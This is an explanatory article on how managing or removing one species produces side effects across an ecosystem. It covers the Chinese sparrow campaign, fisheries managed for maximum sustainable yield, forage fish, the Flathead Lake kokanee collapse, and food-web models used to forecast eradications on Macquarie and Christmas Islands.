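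That is roughly what the team found. Before 1958, harvests in sparrow-friendly counties were not falling relative to harvests elsewhere. From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows (a typical difference between counties) lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Adding up the losses, the team attributes 19.6% of the national fall in crop output during the famine to the killing of sparrows.

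The main risk with this method is that something else may have hit the same counties in the same years. The campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly, which disrupted agriculture. The team found that a county's suitability for sparrows was only weakly related to its suitability for the main crops, and that the effect remained after accounting for steel production, livestock and other features of the period. They also looked at sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts can't reach them. Sweet potato output did not fall in sparrow-friendly counties, though a general collapse in farming would probably have reduced it. This evidence is weakened by the government's decision to let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves from 1960.

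Frank and colleagues have no systematic records of insects, so the middle step of the explanation rests on anecdotes. They also call the house sparrow the dominant species, while 10,000 Birds' *Ask a birder how did killing sparrows contribute to mass starvation* names the Eurasian tree sparrow as the main target. If they mapped habitat for the wrong species, the map would be a poor guide to where the sparrows had been. Provinces with higher habitat suitability scores did tend to report killing more sparrows, which is somewhat reassuring, but the relationship is noisy.

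The team's estimate of deaths is less secure than its estimate of lost crops. The team attributes nearly two million deaths, about 6.5% of the famine's total, to the loss of the sparrows. Deaths rose more in sparrow-friendly counties in 1960, the worst year. But over 1958 to 1961 as a whole, the link between deaths and a county's suitability for sparrows is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it nearly vanishes once the team allows for how well each county suited different crops. Comparing the more suitable half of the counties with the less suitable half gives a clearer result, with about five extra deaths a year per 1,000 people in the more suitable half. The campaign probably caused many deaths, but two million is a rough figure.

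Lost crops were only part of the reason people starved. The state took a share of each county's grain, and in 1960 it took more from counties well suited to sparrows, even though their harvests had fallen. Frank and colleagues think the central government expected better harvests there because the sparrows were gone. They doubt that the loss of the sparrows would have caused so many deaths without the grain demands.

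### Mistakes and choices

Mao had the relevant facts before the campaign began. The biologist Zhu Xi warned that sparrows ate insects, and described how Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate them in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new ones. The leadership still mistakenly believed that killing sparrows would produce more grain, and as late as 1960 a vice premier praised the campaign for raising yields. The Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on the costs and benefits of sparrows in November 1959, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs. Once the leadership accepted the evidence that the campaign was defeating its own purpose, it had no reason to continue.

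Managing the Kaibab for deer was a similar mistake, if the classic story is right. The deer starved in a preserve meant for them. The preserve's managers had less warning than Mao, and they had no reliable deer count that could have shown them the problem in time.

Better knowledge would change much less on grouse moors. A person who shoots a hen harrier knows what it eats and means to get rid of it. The estate gains grouse, while people who value harriers bear the loss and have no say in how the moor is run, so this is a matter for law and enforcement. The dispute over burning on peat is partly about facts and partly a conflict of interest, and each side tends to favour the evidence that suits it.

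The large deer herds in the eastern United States began more as a mistake, but keeping them became more of a choice. The United States Forest Service has studied deer and forests in Pennsylvania since the 1940s, so officials have known for decades that large herds damage forests. Hunters benefit from abundant deer, while landowners lose future timber. But with fewer people hunting, some states might struggle to reduce their herds even if they decided to.

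Alaska has openly chosen to favour caribou and the people who eat them, many of them Alaska Natives who depend on hunting for food. A reasonable person could put that serious interest ahead of protecting some bears. But the board first made the choice without considering how many bears there were, so it could not know what it was giving up. The state constitution also limits the choice. Trustees for Alaska's *Court ruling lets State kill bears in southwest Alaska despite ongoing lawsuit* (2026) explains that the constitution requires the state to maintain wildlife populations in perpetuity, and that Alaska's Supreme Court has held that this includes bears.

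## What happens when each fish stock is managed for its own maximum yield?

The standard target for managing a fish stock, a population that managers treat as one unit, is its maximum sustainable yield (MSY). The US National Research Council's *Dynamic Changes in Marine Ecosystems* (2006) defines MSY as the largest average catch that people can keep taking from a stock under existing environmental conditions without significantly affecting its reproduction. United States law bases catch targets on MSY but also requires managers to reduce the catch for relevant economic, social or ecological reasons.

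### Where the target comes from

The simplest derivation assumes logistic growth, the same pattern as in the equation for island rats without cats. A small stock adds few fish because it has few parents, and a crowded one adds few because food is short. If N is the weight of fish in the sea:

growth per year = rN(1 − N/K)

r is again the growth rate when numbers are low, and K the largest stock the environment can support. A catch equal to the growth leaves the stock unchanged, so the largest sustainable catch is the highest value this expression can reach. Growth is zero when there are no fish and zero again at K. The slope of the curve, r − 2rN/K, is zero at N = K/2, so growth peaks when the stock is at half its maximum size:

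MSY = r × K/2 × (1 − 1/2) = rK/4

If a hypothetical stock has a maximum growth rate (r) of 0.4 a year and an unfished size (K) of 1,000 tonnes, its maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is 100 tonnes a year, taken when the stock is at 500 tonnes. The fishing rate that produces this yield, called F_MSY, is 0.2 a year.

Now suppose that a seabird eats this fish but is too rare to affect the stock. Each year 12% of the birds die. The number of young they raise is proportional to the amount of fish in the sea, and they replace their losses only if there are at least 600 tonnes. At 500 tonnes, new birds add only 10% a year, so the population shrinks by 2% a year and halves in about 35 years. The fish stock is exactly on target throughout, so even a perfect survey of the fish would not detect the birds' decline.

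Saving this bird would reduce the catch only slightly. The yield curve is nearly flat around its peak, so the fishery could still take 96 tonnes a year with 600 tonnes of fish left in the sea. If the bird needed 900 tonnes, the sustainable catch would drop to 36 tonnes a year, and the choice would be much harder.

The derivation also treats r and K as fixed, but a stock's surplus growth depends partly on its predators, prey and competitors, which other boats may be catching. In *Moving towards ecosystem-based Fisheries management* (2015), Moffitt, Punt and colleagues therefore warn that it may be impossible for several stocks to reach their MSY at the same time.

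### Fishing every stock at its own best rate

Walters, Christensen and colleagues (2005), in *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment*, simulated fishing every species at its own F_MSY, the fishing rate that should give its maximum sustainable yield, in 11 model ecosystems. They used Ecosim, a computer model of who eats whom in a food web, and fitted it to long records from real ecosystems so that it reproduced how species had responded to past fishing.

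The food webs generally deteriorated severely, especially through the loss of top predators. A predator's F_MSY is calculated as if its food supply will not decline, but under this policy boats catch both the predator and its prey. In most of the models, catches also differed greatly from the single-species predictions. Some were higher and some lower, and a species' position in the food chain did not consistently predict which.

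BCcampus' *Tutorial* (2024), part of a textbook on the software, uses a small teaching model, Anchovy Bay, to show how the predictions go wrong. It calculates MSY for each species twice, once holding all the other species constant, as a single-species assessment does, and once letting them respond. The catches below are in the model's own units.

| Species | MSY with other species held constant | MSY with other species responding |
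|---|---|---|
| Cod | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Whiting | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Mackerel | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Anchovy | 1.56 | 3.15 |
| Shrimp | 2.46 | 0.62 |

The simpler calculation is almost right for cod. For shrimp, it predicts about four times the yield that the full model does, because it leaves out the competition between shrimp boats and the shrimp's predators. For anchovy, it predicts about half the full model's yield, although the program's search ended before it had confirmed the anchovy's peak.

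The 2005 simulations are a warning about a policy that nobody has fully applied. They applied F_MSY to every stock, including forage fish, the small species that larger animals eat. In reality, people had fished some forage species only lightly, which left predators a reserve of food. The National Research Council also cautioned that this was a single study and that managers needed more like it.

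Ecosim relies on a disputed assumption that predators can reach only part of their prey at any time, because animals hide or stay in safer places. According to a review from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the International Whaling Commission called the biology behind this assumption "controversial and uncertain", since few observations can distinguish it from the alternative. Even if a model reproduces the past well, its predictions can still be wrong for fishing pressures that no ecosystem has experienced.

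Top predators have not generally collapsed in real fisheries either. According to *Fishing Down Marine Food Webs*, on the University of Washington website Sustainable Fisheries UW, species low in the food chain, such as abalone and oysters, are more likely to collapse from fishing.

Walters and colleagues also tried a more cautious policy that set every fishing rate at 70% of F_MSY, and the ecosystems did better overall. In the invented example, that rate would leave 650 tonnes of fish in the sea, enough for the seabird, and the fishery would still catch 91 tonnes a year.

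### How much do predators depend on forage fish?

Forage fish such as anchovy, sardine and herring eat plankton, and larger fish, seabirds and marine mammals eat them. Forage fish make up more than 30% of the world's fish landings, and most of that becomes fishmeal for livestock and farmed fish.

In *Impacts of Fishing Low-Trophic Level Species on Marine Ecosystems*, Smith, Brown and colleagues (2011) modelled the effects of catching forage species, which are low in the food chain, in the North Sea and the waters off Peru, southern Africa, California and south-eastern Australia. They used three types of ecosystem model so that the results would not depend on the assumptions of one. In each model, they chose up to five kinds of forage species, including krill (small shrimp-like animals), and simulated fishing each one separately, at levels ranging from none to enough to wipe it out. They held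 fishing of all other species at its current level and recorded which other groups of animals changed.

Achieving the maximum sustainable yield required reducing a forage species by about 60% from its unfished level. This sometimes had large effects on the rest of the ecosystem, with some groups changing by more than 60%. Reducing the forage species by only 25% did much less harm overall and lowered the long-term catch by slightly under 20%. It would also take less than half as much fishing in most cases, so boats would save money.

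The harm varied widely between species and places. Off Peru, catching anchovy had large effects and catching sardine had small ones, while off southern Africa catching sardine had the larger effects. Off California and south-eastern Australia, catching either had little effect. Catching forage species that made up a large share of the animal life consistently had large effects, as did catching many of those linked to an unusually large number of other species. Peruvian anchovy accounts for up to 35% of the weight of all consumers in its ecosystem.

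Marine mammals and seabirds were harmed more often than they benefited, but most of the effects on them were small. The results therefore support strict limits on certain forage fish more than a single rule for all of them. Smith and colleagues advised against using the models to set particular catch limits, because the choice of model affects which animals suffer.

In 2012 the Lenfest Forage Fish Task Force, a group of marine scientists, recommended leaving more forage fish in the water for predators. Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2017) challenged this advice in *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?* They found little correlation between the abundance of forage fish and that of their predators, as Sustainable Fisheries UW explains in *Impacts of fishing forage fish on the fish that feed on forage*. Forage fish populations boom and crash naturally, so their predators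 should be good at finding other food. Predators also eat far more forage fish than boats catch.

Walters, who led the 2005 simulations, also co-wrote this critique, so someone can evidently believe that fishing everything at F_MSY would ruin a food web and still doubt that existing forage fisheries do much harm to predators.

The task force replied in *The strong connection between forage fish and their predators* (Pikitch, Boersma and colleagues, 2017). Hilborn's group responded in a letter that the task force's models had left out important biology, including the large natural swings in forage fish numbers. The industry news site Saving Seafood reprinted the letter.

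Free and colleagues (2021) cite field studies showing that fishing for forage fish can reduce seabirds' breeding success. But they also note that many marine predators travel widely and eat a varied diet, and that those that return to fixed breeding sites tend to choose places where prey is plentiful and stable.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. A weak correlation does not rule out harm, because a long-lived seabird may take years to decline after its food runs short, and a count of fish across a whole region can miss a shortage around one colony. A model that includes too few alternative foods for predators will predict harm even if none would occur. The invented seabird has a fixed need for 600 tonnes of one fish, and the dispute is largely about how many real predators depend on a single species in this way.

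The case for protection is strongest around breeding colonies, because penguins, seals and nesting seabirds cannot follow fish far while raising young. Some managers have closed sand eel fisheries in parts of the North Sea to help seabirds breed. But as with the Cook's petrels on Little Barrier Island, fewer chicks do not necessarily mean a smaller population.

### Shrimp, salmon and eagles at Flathead Lake

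*Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement* (Spencer, McClelland and Stanford, 1991) describes how an attempt to produce more kokanee in Flathead Lake, Montana, helped to destroy them. Kokanee are landlocked salmon that were first stocked in the lake in 1916 and became its main sport fish. They were also forage fish, and people counted both the kokanee and one of their predators as the kokanee disappeared.

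In 1949, managers in British Columbia put opossum shrimp, one to two centimetres long, into Kootenay Lake to feed rainbow trout, but the kokanee grew much larger instead. Other agencies then stocked the shrimp in more than 100 lakes, mainly to increase kokanee. Montana's wildlife department released them into three lakes upstream of Flathead Lake between 1968 and 1975, and by 1981 the shrimp had drifted down into Flathead.

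The plan depended on kokanee eating the shrimp, but kokanee rarely encountered them while feeding. Kokanee feed by day in the top 30 metres. The shrimp spend the day near the bottom and rise at night, when kokanee can't hunt them well. Kootenay had been an exception because currents there swept shrimp into a shallow bay where they could not hide.

The shrimp also ate water fleas, the tiny crustaceans that kokanee prefer, and water flea density fell from 2.8 to 0.35 per litre. The kokanee salmon population collapsed within a few years, and the animals that gathered to eat the fish at McDonald Creek, the salmon's main spawning stream in Glacier National Park, soon left.

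| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Kokanee in McDonald Creek, peak count | 26,000–118,000 a year (1979–85) | 330 (1987), 50 (1989) |
| Kokanee caught by anglers | Often over 100,000 a year (until 1985) | Under 6,000 (1987), none reported (1988–89) |
| Bald eagles at the creek, peak count | 639 (1981) | 25 (1989) |
| Visits to the eagle viewing area | 46,500 (1983) | Under 1,000 (1989) |

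The eagle and visitor figures compare exceptionally good years with the worst, which exaggerates the contrast. But peak eagle numbers closely tracked peak kokanee numbers from 1979 to 1989. Nobody had comparable counts of grizzly bears, but observers had seen them dive to the bottom of five-metre pools for dead salmon, and one bear with a missing ear came back for 11 autumns in a row. After the collapse, bears were far less common along the creek in autumn.

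The shrimp were probably the main cause, though the kokanee were already under pressure. Two hydroelectric dams had changed water levels in the river and the lake, which reportedly dried out spawning areas and killed eggs, and anglers often took at least half the adults in a year. Lake trout also eat kokanee, and young lake trout may have survived better with shrimp to eat. But the dams were more than 35 years old, and the kokanee had sustained a large fishery until the mid-1980s. Similar shrimp introductions had also preceded kokanee declines in other lakes.

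Researchers who had marked and radio-tracked the eagles found that at least several hundred still passed through on migration but moved on quickly, so their disappearance from the creek does not mean that they died. Spencer and colleagues feared that more eagles, especially young ones, would die in winter without the salmon, but had no evidence yet that this had happened. The eagles' movement partly supports Hilborn's point about mobile predators, but that point has limits, because the bison and elk carcasses and wild salmon that eagles once ate in the region were by then scarce or gone.

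Unlike the managers in the invented fishery, those at Flathead also missed their own target. They wanted more kokanee and ended up with almost none, much as Mao's campaign against sparrows reduced the harvest it was meant to increase. The eagles had also been feeding on an introduced fish, so the size of the loss depends on the baseline. Compared with 1981, the creek lost a large gathering of eagles, but no such gathering was recorded there before 1939.

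The lake's biological station, FLBS, reports that non-native species still dominate the lake and that algae have increased. It attributes the increase to the shrimp, which eat the animals that graze on algae. Spencer and colleagues had found only a slight increase, and their experiments suggested that extra nutrients in the water caused it, not the shrimp. The shrimp's effect on fish and eagles is much better established than any effect on algae.

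### Changing the target

Ecosystem-based fisheries management sets catch limits for a whole community of species instead of for each stock alone. A more modest version keeps a separate limit for each stock but adjusts it for predators, prey or habitat. Moffitt and colleagues give examples of what this changes:

- In the Southern Ocean, the international commission that regulates fishing requires the spawning stock of krill to stay at 75% of its unfished level, so that there is enough for predators. This is the same level that Smith and colleagues examined for forage species in general.
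- Off the west coast of the United States, managers set catches of forage species below their single-species MSY for the same reason.
- In the eastern Bering Sea, the total catch of groundfish (fish that live near the bottom) cannot exceed 2 million tonnes a year. If the limits for individual stocks add up to more, managers have to reduce some of them. The Gulf of Alaska has a similar cap, but it has never constrained the catch.

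A cap on the total makes sense because the stocks share the same food web. In a comparison of models of 13 northern hemisphere ecosystems, the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) of the whole system was almost always less than the sum of the stocks' separate MSYs. In a model of the waters off southern Africa, it was greater than the sum, partly because fishing removed some of the predators and competitors that had limited other stocks.

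That exception shows a weakness in aiming only for the largest total catch. One way to catch more small fish is to remove the big fish that eat them, and proposals to cull seals rest on similar reasoning. A total-yield target could therefore harm predators as much as separate targets do. To protect them, managers need to set a minimum population for predators or their prey, or to count the value of living animals as well as the catch. The National Research Council points out that economists know far less about that value than about the price of fish.

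Some fishers also have to catch less. If cod eat capelin, leaving more capelin in the sea helps the cod fleet at the expense of the capelin fleet. On the east coast of North America, rebuilding cod would mean fewer lobsters for the people who now catch them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Research Points to the Need for Caution in Managing Forage Fish* (2014) describes an attempt to measure such trade-offs. For 594 predator-prey pairs from 27 food-web models, the researchers calculated how a slightly larger catch of each forage fish would change the catch of its predator. Managers can use such calculations to inform their choice, but they still have to judge which fleet should give way.

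Ecosystem-based management is much more common in law and policy than in catch limits. The United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union all call for some form of it. Yet Moffitt and colleagues found in 2015 that single-species management was still the norm worldwide, and in 2026 most scientific advice on catches still starts from the condition of one stock. Many stocks lack the data for even a single-species model, so reliable models of the ecosystem around them are a long way off.

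### Why single-stock limits are still worth having

Defenders of single-stock limits argue that ending overfishing restores much of an ecosystem by itself. In the invented fishery, for example, suppose that overfishing has reduced the stock to 200 tonnes. The fishery can then sustain a catch of only 64 tonnes a year, and the seabirds decline by 8% a year, halving in about eight years. Rebuilding the stock to the single-species target, the MSY level of 500 tonnes, allows a larger catch and slows the birds' decline to 2% a year, but does not stop it.

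This matters because many fisheries have repeatedly fished far above the rate that would produce MSY, according to the National Research Council. Centrally set catch limits have reduced or prevented overfishing in many fisheries, but have failed in others. They are also easier to agree on than an ecosystem plan, because a fleet that accepts a lower catch now can expect a larger one later. Under an ecosystem plan, the benefit may go to a different fleet or to none.

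Managers can leave more fish in the sea without a complete model of the food web. Where there is no good ecosystem model, the National Research Council recommends aiming for some percentage of MSY. It suggests at least treating F_MSY as a limit instead of a target, as a United Nations agreement on fish stocks that cross national boundaries already does.

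## Can the side effects be predicted before acting?

Since the late 1960s, ecologists have had a standard method for working out how a lasting change in one species will affect the others. It requires estimates of how strongly each species affects the rest. These are usually poor, so the method is better at showing which species are at risk than at forecasting what will happen to them.

### The community matrix

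A common starting point is the Lotka–Volterra model, which has one equation for each species. The equation for species 1 is:

growth per head of species 1 = r₁ + a₁₁n₁ + a₁₂n₂ + a₁₃n₃ + …

n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of each species, and r₁ is how fast species 1 grows when all of them are scarce. a₁₂ is the amount by which each individual of species 2 raises or lowers that growth. a₁₁ is the effect of species 1 on itself, which is normally negative because crowded animals compete for food and space.

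The a's from all the equations form a grid that ecologists call the community matrix, A. Each row holds the effects on one species, and each column holds the effects of one species. Koslicki and Novak (2018) define the entries using whole-population growth instead of growth per head, but both definitions predict the same directions of change.

A press perturbation is a lasting change imposed on one species, such as a permanent cull. The other species respond to it and then to one another. If the system settles down again, every growth rate returns to zero. Let u be the list of imposed changes in growth and x the list of long-run changes in numbers. The new balance requires:

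Ax + u = 0, so x = −A⁻¹u

The inverse matrix A⁻¹ reverses multiplication by A. Each column of −A⁻¹ gives the long-run response of every species to a press on one of them, including all indirect effects.

This matrix uses invented numbers for an island like Macquarie. Each species' effect on itself is −1, and b is the harm rabbits do to petrels by digging up their burrows.

| | Effect of cats | Effect of rabbits | Effect of plants | Effect of petrels |
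|---|---|---|---|---|
| On cats | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On rabbits | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| On plants | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| On petrels | −0.5 | −b | 0 | −1 |

(Real cats need prey, but here managers decide how many cats there are, so the other entries in the cats' row can be zero.)

Suppose managers hold cats one unit lower. If R, P and S are the long-run changes in rabbits, plants and petrels, the last three rows give:

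- Rabbits: 0.5 − R + 0.5P = 0
- Plants: −0.5R − P = 0
- Petrels: 0.5 − bR − S = 0

The plants' equation gives P = −0.5R. Putting that into the rabbits' equation gives 0.5 − 1.25R = 0, so rabbits rise by 0.4 and plants fall by 0.2. Petrels change by 0.5 − 0.4b, so they gain if b is below 1.25 and lose if it is above.

The 0.4 is the sum of the effects along every route from cats to rabbits. The direct effect of losing the cats is 0.5. But more rabbits mean fewer plants, which in turn means fewer rabbits, so each trip round that loop multiplies the effect by −0.25. The total is 0.5 − 0.125 + 0.031 − …, which comes to 0.4.

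These are long-run results, and the first few years can look different. If b is 2, petrels increase at first, because the cats are gone and the rabbits haven't multiplied yet, but they end up 0.3 units below where they started. A manager who counted only petrels and stopped counting early would wrongly conclude that removing the cats had helped them in the long run.

### Why the direction is often uncertain

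In the example, rabbits increase and plants decrease whatever the sizes of the effects, provided the signs of the effects are right and the system settles. Whether petrels increase or decrease depends on those sizes, because cats affect them in two opposing ways, directly and through rabbits.

Let a be the size of the cats' effect on rabbits, b the size of the rabbits' effect on petrels, and d the size of the cats' direct effect on petrels. Removing the cats harms the petrels when ab is greater than 1.25d. If a manager knows a, b and d only to within a factor of ten each, the highest possible value of ab/d is 1,000 times the lowest. Unless that whole range falls on one side of 1.25, the manager cannot tell whether removing the cats would help the petrels.

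In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis found that the long-run effects of a press (a sustained disturbance) on a whole food web were hard to predict, even when researchers knew the direct effects to within a factor of ten. They often could not tell whether a species would increase or decrease, or which interactions would matter most. Yodzis also warned against using short-term observations to estimate the long-term effect.

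Few food webs have been measured even to within a factor of ten. Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009), in *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, applied the inverse-matrix method to nine real food webs with fully quantified feeding links, and noted that the vast majority of published webs lack such measurements.

A mistake about a single link can also make many predictions wrong. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Predictability of Qualitative Food Web Dynamics*, Rockow (2021) simulated 14 food webs of about ten species each. In the worst case, misjudging the strength of one interaction reversed 40% of the predicted responses. Errors in how strongly a species limits itself generally affected the predictions least, which is mildly reassuring because modellers often have to guess those values, as in the example.

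Leaving out a species can be as serious an error as misjudging a number. If the island also has rats, which cats eat and which eat the same plants as the rabbits, removing the cats could let the rats increase so much that the rabbits run short of food and decline. Even the prediction that rabbits would increase therefore depends on a correct food web.

### Would culling seals help the hake fishery?

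Reducing the number of Cape fur seals off southern Africa may not leave more hake, a valuable fish, to catch. Seals eat hake, but they also eat other fish that eat or compete with young hake. Yodzis (2001), in *Must top predators be culled for the sake of fisheries?*, addressed the question for top predators in general after modelling the southern African case in detail.

The model included about 28 million pathways through the food web from seals to hake. Yodzis ran it with many plausible combinations of interaction strengths. A cull was more likely to reduce the total catch of the main commercial species than to increase it, although the catch did increase in some versions of the model.

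The 28 million are pathways, and their number doesn't show how likely a cull is to help. The David Suzuki Foundation, a Canadian environmental group, mistakenly describes the figure as the number of possible outcomes and likens the chance of helping one species by reducing another to "lottery-ticket odds". In the four-species example, there are infinitely many pathways from cats to rabbits, since an effect can go round the loop any number of times, but they still add up to 0.4. Long pathways usually contribute very little to the total. It is still unsafe to assume that a cull will help, because a few strong pathways may oppose one another.

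Other modellers have left out most of the food web. In 1995 Punt and Butterworth built a model of the same fishery that included little more than the two species of hake, the seals and other predatory fish. A small model needs fewer numbers, so researchers can check each one more carefully. Its results are also clearer than those of a full food-web model, but partly because it omits parts of the ecosystem that might have led to different results.

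### Forecasts for Macquarie and Christmas Island

When modellers don't know how strongly species affect one another, they can work from whether each effect is positive or negative. For example, they record that cats harm rabbits and rabbits harm plants, run the model with many different strengths for these effects, and look for results that recur in most runs. Ecologists call this qualitative modelling.

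Ben Raymond of the Australian Antarctic Division and colleagues, including Bergstrom, used models to forecast the effects of removing Macquarie Island's rabbits, rats and mice. They combined results from a large number of possible models because nobody was sure how all the species interacted. They published the forecast in early 2011, a few months before helicopters baited the whole island. ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011) reproduces their summary.

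The firmest result was that managers should remove all three species together. If they removed only one or two, the models predicted that the remaining pests would generally keep harming native wildlife. The models also predicted that tall tussock would recover, as would seabirds that nest in burrows or on the surface.

Other results suggested that the mice might survive, and that two small non-native birds, redpolls and starlings, might multiply once the mammals had gone, possibly harming invertebrates and plants. Pyper reports in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* that mice survived in nearly half of the scenarios that targeted all three mammals. Rats seemed to suppress mice on parts of the island, so poisoning the rats would remove that check on the mice. Raymond added that it is hard to reach every mouse, and that eradications on other islands had failed more often with mice than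 with rats.

The tussock and the petrels recovered, but this supports the models only slightly, because the project aimed for those recoveries and almost everyone expected them. Springer reports that the mice did not survive, but one success is compatible with a risk of nearly a half that they would. Whether mice survive also depends on how thoroughly a team spreads its bait, which a food web can't represent. Early anecdotal evidence did not suggest harm to invertebrates.

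The figure of nearly half the scenarios also depends on which strengths the modellers tried. A different but equally reasonable range could give a different share, so the figure is not a probability.

In *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, Han, Kristensen and colleagues (2020) studied the cats and black rats on Christmas Island. They counted how many models predicted each outcome, but the results were too ambiguous to guide managers. They then used a method that identifies which combinations of responses are possible, regardless of how many models predict them, and reduces those combinations to simple rules.

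The four-species example has a rule of this kind. If cats are removed and petrels decline, rabbits must have increased, because nothing else in that model could have harmed the petrels. This holds for any value of b. Managers can't use the rule to predict whether petrels will decline, but they can use it to identify rabbits as the species to monitor, and to control if petrels do decline.

On Christmas Island, the rules indicated that controlling cats alone was risky for native species and that controlling rats as well would reduce the risk. Han and colleagues advised managers with limited money to prioritize rat control in places where the most valued native species might suffer. This useful advice required no estimate of how many rats a cat eats. But rules of this kind don't estimate how likely a possible harm is, so a cautious manager could spend money preventing harm that would never have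 happened.

### Can groups of models do better?

Ensemble ecosystem modelling uses actual growth rates and interaction strengths, chosen at random because nobody has measured them. As Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2023), in *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks*, explain, modellers usually proceed as follows:

1. They draw the food web and choose a plausible range for each growth rate and interaction strength.
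2. They pick a value at random from each range and calculate where the populations would settle.
3. They keep the model only if every species survives there and the populations return to those levels after a small disturbance.
4. When they have enough models, they simulate the planned action in all of them and compare the results.

The third step rejects nearly every random set of values. For one ecosystem of 15 species, fewer than one in a million passed. Vollert and colleagues devised a faster search that repeatedly adjusts the sets that come closest to passing. In one case it reduced the computing time from 108 days to 6 hours and produced equivalent predictions. The faster search lets researchers model larger food webs but doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

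The third step assumes that the species can live together indefinitely at steady levels, which is odd for an island where rabbits and cats have been driving native species out. *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* (Vollert, Drovandi and Adams, 2024) tests how much this assumption matters. It simulates removing half the dingoes from a semi-arid Australian ecosystem, using four different rules for which models to keep. The table shows how many of the models predicted fewer small vertebrates 35 days later than if managers had left the dingoes alone.

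| Rule for keeping a model | Models predicting fewer small vertebrates |
|---|---|
| All species survive at stable levels | 92% |
| The same, with those levels inside limits set by experts | 55% |
| Populations stay inside experts' limits during a set period | 64% |
| The same, with no unrealistically fast changes | 66% |

Under the usual rule, a manager would have concluded with some confidence that culling dingoes harms small vertebrates. Under the other rules, the models agreed little more than they would by chance. The experiment shows that 92% agreement can come from an assumption all the models share, but it doesn't show which rule is right, because nobody compared the predictions with a real cull.

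Vollert and colleagues take this as a reason to stop assuming stable coexistence. But agreement falls from 92% to 55% under the second rule, which keeps that assumption and only adds the experts' limits. Most of the false confidence in this case therefore seems to have come from models with implausibly large or small populations, and asking people who know the place would remove many of those models.

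### How accurate are the forecasts?

If managers have records of how populations have changed, modellers can use them to estimate how strongly species interact. Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020), in *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, tested this on 1,000 simulated ecosystems with two to nine species. They simulated 20 years of imperfect monitoring in each, fitted models to the records, and used the models to forecast how eradicating a predator would affect the other species ten years later. The models predicted the direction of change correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More frequent and more accurate counts improved the forecasts.

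These conditions were very favourable. The models had the correct food web, and the simulated populations had no random good and bad years and followed the same type of equation as the models. None of this is true of a real island, so 70% is probably close to the best that managers could hope for with ordinary monitoring.

In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) fitted models to another team's counts of ciliates, which are single-celled aquatic organisms. The ciliates had been kept in small containers, with three to five species in each, and counted by video every day for 19 days. For each of 110 containers, the modellers found 500 models that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated a press (a sustained change) on each species. The effect on another species was ambiguous 91% of the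 time, meaning that fewer than 85% of the models agreed on whether it would gain or lose.

The team also fitted models to the first 18 days and used them to forecast the last day. None of the 50 best models came within 25% of the true number for every species in any container. Assuming that nothing would change from one day to the next worked about as well. The models fitted the past well, but they agreed in fewer than 1% of interactions on whether the two species competed, helped each other or were predator and prey.

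That paper's title overstates what the experiment showed. Nobody culled any ciliates to test the predictions, so the 91% measures how often the models disagreed with one another, not how often they were wrong. The study counted a 75% majority among the models as ambiguous, though that majority might well have been right. The models also started without information about which species ate which, whereas any manager knows, for example, that cats eat rabbits. Knowing the food web in advance is a large part of why the simulated forecasts of Adams and colleagues did better.

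But Lubiana Botelho's team is right that real ecosystems are harder to predict in most other ways. They have far more species, changing weather and much worse data, since few agencies have daily counts of any species. Holt, Dwyer and Lester (2025), in *Structural model sensitivity alters predictions and affects management decision-making ability*, add that predictions can change with how a model represents the system, so fitting its numbers more carefully would not remove all the uncertainty.

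*The Forecast Trap* (2022) shows, with classic examples from fisheries, that managers who choose the model with the best forecasts can end up with fewer fish or less income. Several models can fit the same observations. If the chosen model is wrong about conditions that the managers never let arise, new data will keep matching its forecasts, and the managers will grow more confident while the results get worse. The paper recommends keeping a broader set of models in use.

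### What managers can know in advance

A simple diagram of which species eat which, and which compete, is enough to identify many of the species at risk. It would have shown that removing cats from Macquarie Island could lead to more rabbits and less vegetation, and that removing pigs from Santa Cruz Island could lead eagles to prey more on foxes.

The same diagram shows what to monitor. Managers can predict the direction of the effect on a species when every route to it has the same sign, but when the signs conflict, they also need to count the species along those routes. In the example, this means counting rabbits as well as petrels, because rabbits change first and removing cats can harm petrels only through them. Managers can also set a limit on rabbit numbers beforehand and have a way of controlling them ready.

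A partial cull may show the direction in which other species will shift before managers commit to a full one. In *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, Liang (2026) proved that in the Lotka–Volterra model, any lasting change to one species' own growth moves all the others along the same straight line, however large the change. Measuring the populations once before the change and once after they have all settled is enough to find that line without knowing the interaction matrix A.

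Suppose managers in the example reduce cats by 0.2 units, wait, and find that petrels have risen by 0.02. Holding cats a full unit lower should then raise petrels by 0.1. The managers would not need to know b, though they could work out that it must be 1.

This would be a great help if real ecosystems behaved in the same way, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- The populations have to settle (or fluctuate around a steady average) before the second measurement. That could take many years, during which the remaining cats would go on eating petrels.
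- The line bends when a species disappears. If the rabbits in the example ate the plants to extinction, each further unit of cats removed would add 0.5 units of rabbits instead of 0.4, and petrels would start to lose at a b of 1 instead of 1.25.
- The line is straight only if the other species respond in proportion to one another's numbers. A cat that has eaten its fill stops killing rabbits however many there are, which would make the line a curve.
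- Nothing else can change in the meantime. On Macquarie the virus ran out, which altered the rabbits' growth independently of the cats.

Liang suggests testing the result on laboratory communities of microbes, which settle much faster than an island does.

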